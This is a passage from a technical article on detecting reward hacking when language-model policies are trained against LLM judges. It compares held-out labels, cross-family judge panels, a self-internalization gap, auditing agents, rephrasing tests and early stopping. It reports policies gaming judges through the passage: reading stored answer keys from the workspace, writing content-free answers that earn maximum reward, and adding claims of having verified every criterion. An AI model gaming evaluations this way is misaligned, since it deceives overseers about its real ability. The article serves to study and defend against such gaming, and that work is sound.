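| Tighter definitions against leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| Score caps for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
| Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

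Only the last change helped noticeably. Wahi concludes that constraining the order of the judge's output works better than telling it what to value. But the gain over the original version is only three directories, so the conclusion needs a larger test.

In response to these failures, Wahi kept the language-model judges but let fixed mechanical checks overrule them. Over about 50 rounds of optimization, the checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. A language-model reviewer had approved six of these, which then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

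Some systems found stored answer keys in their workspace and scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files. An accidental error in one case exposed this. Its reference answer treated an ordinary period as a fatal violation, so no system could have passed it without the answer key. Wahi now deliberately includes an impossible case in test sets and audits any perfect score.

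## How to tell reward hacking from real improvement

Moya and colleagues proved that a developer can't reliably tell from a training log alone whether a judge is accepting wrong answers. Telling hacking from improvement therefore requires either information from outside the training run or an assumption about what hacking looks like on the task.

### A small sample with known answers

The most direct test uses a few hundred prompts kept out of training. The policy answers them at several checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The judge grades each answer, which is also checked against an answer key or by a panel of experts. If the judge accepts more answers at later checkpoints while accuracy stays level, the extra reward isn't coming from better answers. In Wang's maths experiments, acceptance of held-out answers rose in all eleven pairings where it was recorded, with little or no gain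 in accuracy.

A few hundred answers give only a rough estimate of accuracy. With 200 problems, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a real gain of three points would be too small to distinguish from noise. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, comes from the same labels and often changes much more. Under Wang's three-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, while the false-positive rate rose from 27% to 86%. With 134 wrong answers, the standard error of that rate is at most 4.3 points.

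The judge's false-positive rate can also rise because the policy's mistakes have become subtler. One check is to give the judge wrong answers from an equally capable model that was never trained against it. If the judge accepts those just as often, exploitation is unlikely to explain the rise.

Checking against known answers can also raise false alarms. In two of Wang's runs, the policy stopped marking its final answer in the required format. A strict checker put its accuracy at 1% and 6%, but a lenient checker that took the last number in the response found no decline.

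### Other judges, and why they agree too often

A developer without labels can have a judge from another model family grade the answers. This costs little and catches tricks that work only on the training judge. But in the Meta and Yale experiments, a policy that deceived its gold judge also deceived GPT-4.1, so approval from a second judge is weaker evidence than disapproval.

Public benchmarks graded by a model have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues took the policy that had learned to praise itself and tested it on general instructions. On Arena-Hard, which is graded by a model, it scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 for a policy trained without the planted bias. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, its score fell from 31.7 to 23.7.

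Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli recorded where each judge went wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. The average, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

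$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Nine judges would count as nine if their errors were unrelated ($\bar\phi = 0$), and as one if they always erred together. At $\bar\phi = 0.391$, a panel of three would count as 1.7, and even an unlimited number of judges would count as only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, since the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors slightly more alike.

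Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But the panel still counted as only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It counted as 2.0 on a test of choosing the better of two answers, where the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%. Kohli's judges only picked a label or chose between two answers, and their errors may be correlated differently when judges score open-ended writing. None of the material came from a policy trained to fool a judge. Such a policy is likely to find whatever errors its judge makes, and a panel can catch only the errors that its members don't share.

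A developer can label a few answers and use them to correct a judge's verdicts on many more. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that this can at most halve the number of labels needed when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

### The self-internalization gap

To measure the exploitation rate, Mahmoud and colleagues use three frontier models to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. They also propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader and compares how the policy answers with and without access to the rubric.

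At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then use the same policy to calculate how probable each answer is in two settings. One has the rubric in the instructions, and the other has only the user's prompt, as in training. The log-probability is averaged over the answer's tokens, giving $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ with the rubric and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ without it. The gap is the average difference over all 3,000 answers:

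$$\Delta = \frac{1}{3000}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the $j$th answer to prompt $i$. If an answer's log-probability averages −0.8 per token with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the answer contributes −0.4, so a typical token is about two-thirds as probable without the rubric. The gap is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it generated the answers. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric.

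Answers written with access to the rubric make a useful target because they are good by the rubric's standard. In medicine, the panel gave them about 0.81 throughout training, more than twice what the policy's ordinary answers earned under the weak judge. Ordinary answers should become more like these if the policy is learning to satisfy the criteria, but won't necessarily do so if it is learning what a lenient judge will accept.

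The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs, but any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly. Whether they peak together is a harder test. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score peaked together for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the gap peaked 75 steps earlier for the one with 32 billion. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, compared with between 0.45 and 1.81 for stopping at the reward's peak.

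Mahmoud and colleagues also checked whether the gap followed answer length. Answers lengthened most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing, so length doesn't explain the pattern.

The method's main limitation is that it can't detect flaws in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the starting model to the trained one. The method also requires a rubric and access to the policy's probabilities, and the evidence comes from one run per configuration.

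### An agent that reads the log

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent to audit runs from CHERRL, their environment with planted biases. The agent has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses which habit the reward has encouraged, and counts how often that habit appears. It then searches the steps in between for the point where the habit became much more common. In one run, it found answers stuffed with the word "empower".

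The agent flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited a bias. With the better of two underlying models, its estimate of when the exploitation began was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors looked at three answers from each of 16 fixed steps, one step at a time, and missed three of the six runs. Showing one of these monitors the scores didn't help. A single answer that ends with a friendly phrase looks harmless, and the problem is visible only when nearly every answer ends that way. An audit cost about five cents, compared with less than a third of a cent for the simple monitors.

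However, the reported test includes only hacked runs, although CHERRL also produced two runs without hacking. An agent that always raised the alarm would have had the same perfect record. Honest training also changes a policy's style, so the false-alarm rate matters. The agent's explanations were less reliable than its alarms. For example, in the run that rewarded a tone of blessing, one version of the agent attributed the hacking to growing wordiness. The planted habits were also easy to see in the text, unlike the neatly written wrong solutions in Wang's and Zhou's maths experiments.

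An exposure audit before training can tell such an agent which known tricks to look for first.

### Rephrasing the answers

If a judge rewards an answer's content, rewording the answer should leave the score about the same. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, applied this idea to a process reward model, a judge that scores each step of a solution. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against it on problems from a difficult maths competition. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

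They then had the policy solve problems from the following year's competition and had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 once reworded. The share of the gain that vanished was

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} = 43\%$$

The other 57% was not real improvement, since the policy still solved almost nothing. Rewording removes stylistic tricks but does not correct a wrong argument, so the test gives something closer to a minimum estimate of hacking.

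The test also needs a control, because a judge might mark down any reworded text. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording ordinary solutions lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, though on a larger judge from the same series. If the drop were the same for the training judge, the share would be 38% instead of 43%. Other judges may be less consistent. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found in *EST-PRM* that edits that don't affect a solution's correctness can still shift the scores of process reward models, and that different models are vulnerable to different edits.

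A second policy in the same study would probably have passed the rephrasing test. Its judge penalized wrong steps, and the policy learned to write only that it would solve the problem step by step. This sentence earned the maximum reward, and a reworded version would contain no mistakes either. Reading a single answer would have shown that the policy wasn't solving the problem.

### Signs that mislead

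The training reward is the easiest curve to watch but the least informative. Even an early plateau is ambiguous, because the reward of a policy that isn't hacking the judge also levels off once the policy reaches the limit of what it can solve. Testing the judge on a few answers known to be wrong can often distinguish the two cases. Suppose the judge accepted 20% of wrong answers before training, and now accepts nine of ten wrong answers picked at random from the plateau. If its acceptance rate were still 20%, the chance of it accepting at least nine would be about four in a million.

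Accuracy on the answers sampled during training can give a false impression of progress, even though it is measured against the answer key. During training, the policy usually samples at temperature 1, picking each token with the probability it assigns to that token. In greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, and greedy decoding produces the right one. If training raises the 60% to 90%, an effect called sharpening, sampled accuracy rises by 30 points on a problem the policy could already solve.

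Wang tested for it after 50 steps of training against the three-billion-parameter judge.

| Policy | Temperature 1, before | Change | Greedy, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.147 | +0.13 | 0.310 | +0.004 |
| 1.5B | 0.335 | +0.23 | 0.580 | +0.035 |

Sampled accuracy rose most of the way to the greedy level, while the changes in greedy accuracy were too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the improvement was on problems that greedy decoding already solved. This sharpening isn't a sign of hacking, since it also happened in the first 50 steps when Wang used the answer key as the reward. It helps anyone who samples from the model at temperature 1, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the judge taught the policy to solve new problems. Giving the policy four attempts per problem doesn't distinguish sharpening from learning to solve new problems. The share of problems solved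 at least once also rose, by 10 and 20 points, because the original policy often missed problems it was able to solve.

Even a gain on a standard benchmark may depend little on whether the reward was correct. Gupta and Joshi cite *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which random rewards raised a model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. On these figures, only 7.7 points of the larger gain depended on the reward being correct.

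Researchers disagree about why training with spurious rewards can raise scores. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that it prompts Qwen2.5-Math, the model family with the best-known gains, to recall memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) focuses on GRPO's clipping rule. With random rewards, clipped updates carry no information about correctness and mainly change the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over different answers. At least some of the gain would then be similar to sharpening. The paper also notes that the starting scores of Qwen's maths models depend heavily on prompt format, so a poor format can make the later gain look larger.

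*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) instead attributes such gains to abilities that the model already has but doesn't reliably use. One experiment trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained an instruction to solve the maths problem followed by random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was very different. The training data contained no mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. This doesn't rule out memorization, because the model could have seen the test problems before the experiment.

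A run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings is a useful control. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, such a run barely raised accuracy, so most of the gain was due to their judge.

### One invented log

Suppose a policy answers biology questions, and a judge accepts an answer if it meets enough of a rubric's criteria. Experts label 300 sampled answers and 300 greedy ones at each of four checkpoints. The judge's rates are for the sampled answers.

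| | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (share accepted) | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy, sampled | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy, greedy | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| True-positive rate | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Accepted by a second judge | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Self-internalization gap | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.29 | −0.33 |

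The reward climbs steeply and begins to level off after step 200. Sampled accuracy rises by ten points in the first 100 steps, but greedy accuracy rises by only two, which is within the noise, so most of the early improvement is probably sharpening.

Between steps 100 and 200, the reward rises by 16 points while sampled accuracy stays at 50%. Half the answers are wrong at both checkpoints, so the 30-point rise in the false-positive rate accounts for 0.5 × 0.30, or 15 of the 16 points. That rise is nearly six standard errors, whereas the fall in sampled accuracy from 50% to 45% by step 300 is only a little over one. The judge's failure is therefore clear from the labels by step 200, but a decline in the policy is not yet established at step 300.

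The second judge would have misled the developer, because it accepts more answers at every checkpoint. The self-internalization gap peaks at step 200, later than ideal but before the reward does.

Next, the developer rewords the answers. The judge's acceptance rate drops from 0.86 to 0.74 at step 200 and from 0.52 to 0.50 at step 0. The gain between the two steps shrinks from 0.34 to 0.24, so 29% of it depended on wording. An auditing agent reports that 71% of answers at step 200 end by stating that the author has verified every criterion, up from 6% at step 0. Deleting that sentence from the wrong answers lowers the judge's acceptance of them from 80% to 55%, which shows that the sentence earns reward.

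The model was clearly reward hacking by step 200 and had probably started by step 100. The step-100 policy is the one to keep if users will sample from it at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, it isn't detectably better than the developer's original model.

| Sign | What it costs | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out answers | Hundreds of labels per checkpoint | Small changes; errors in reading answers |
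| Judge's false-positive rate on current answers | The same labels | Can rise because mistakes become subtler |
| Second judge or panel | Extra grading | Errors that the judges share |
| Self-internalization gap | Sampling with a rubric; access to probabilities | Faults the rubric leaves out |
| Auditing agent | A few cents per run in CHERRL | Plausible wrong answers; unknown false-alarm rate |
| Rephrasing | Rewording and regrading, plus a control | Wrong or empty content |
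| Training reward | Nothing | Can't separate hacking from progress |
| Accuracy on training samples | An answer key | Counts sharpening as new ability |

### When to stop

Early stopping means ending a run before the policy gets worse, or going back to a checkpoint from before it did. The developer can't see the true reward, so they have to guess where it peaks from one of the signs above or set a limit on steps in advance, as DeepSeek did for its preference reward.

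The first sign of hacking is not necessarily the right point to stop training. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge's false-positive rate crossed the onset threshold before accuracy on the training samples peaked. Stopping at the threshold would have given up some of that rise in accuracy, though the rise was mostly sharpening in the runs Wang checked. Stopping late can do far more harm. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies lost less than two points of panel score by training to the end, but the smaller policy in Wang's experiments lost 24 points of accuracy under the weakest Qwen judge. A developer who doesn't know which kind of decline to expect has good reason to stop early.

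Saving checkpoints regularly makes the choice less urgent. The developer can let the run continue, then use the labels to compare a few widely spaced checkpoints and narrow the search around the best. This wastes some computation, but the developer can still go back to the better policy. The search relies on quality having a single peak, so it could settle on the wrong checkpoint if quality falls and then recovers.

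Choosing the highest-scoring of many checkpoints also overstates its accuracy. If 20 checkpoints were equally accurate and each was measured independently with a standard error of 3.4 points, the highest would appear about six points better than it was. Reusing the same problems at every checkpoint reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The developer should therefore compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting model on the same fresh problems.
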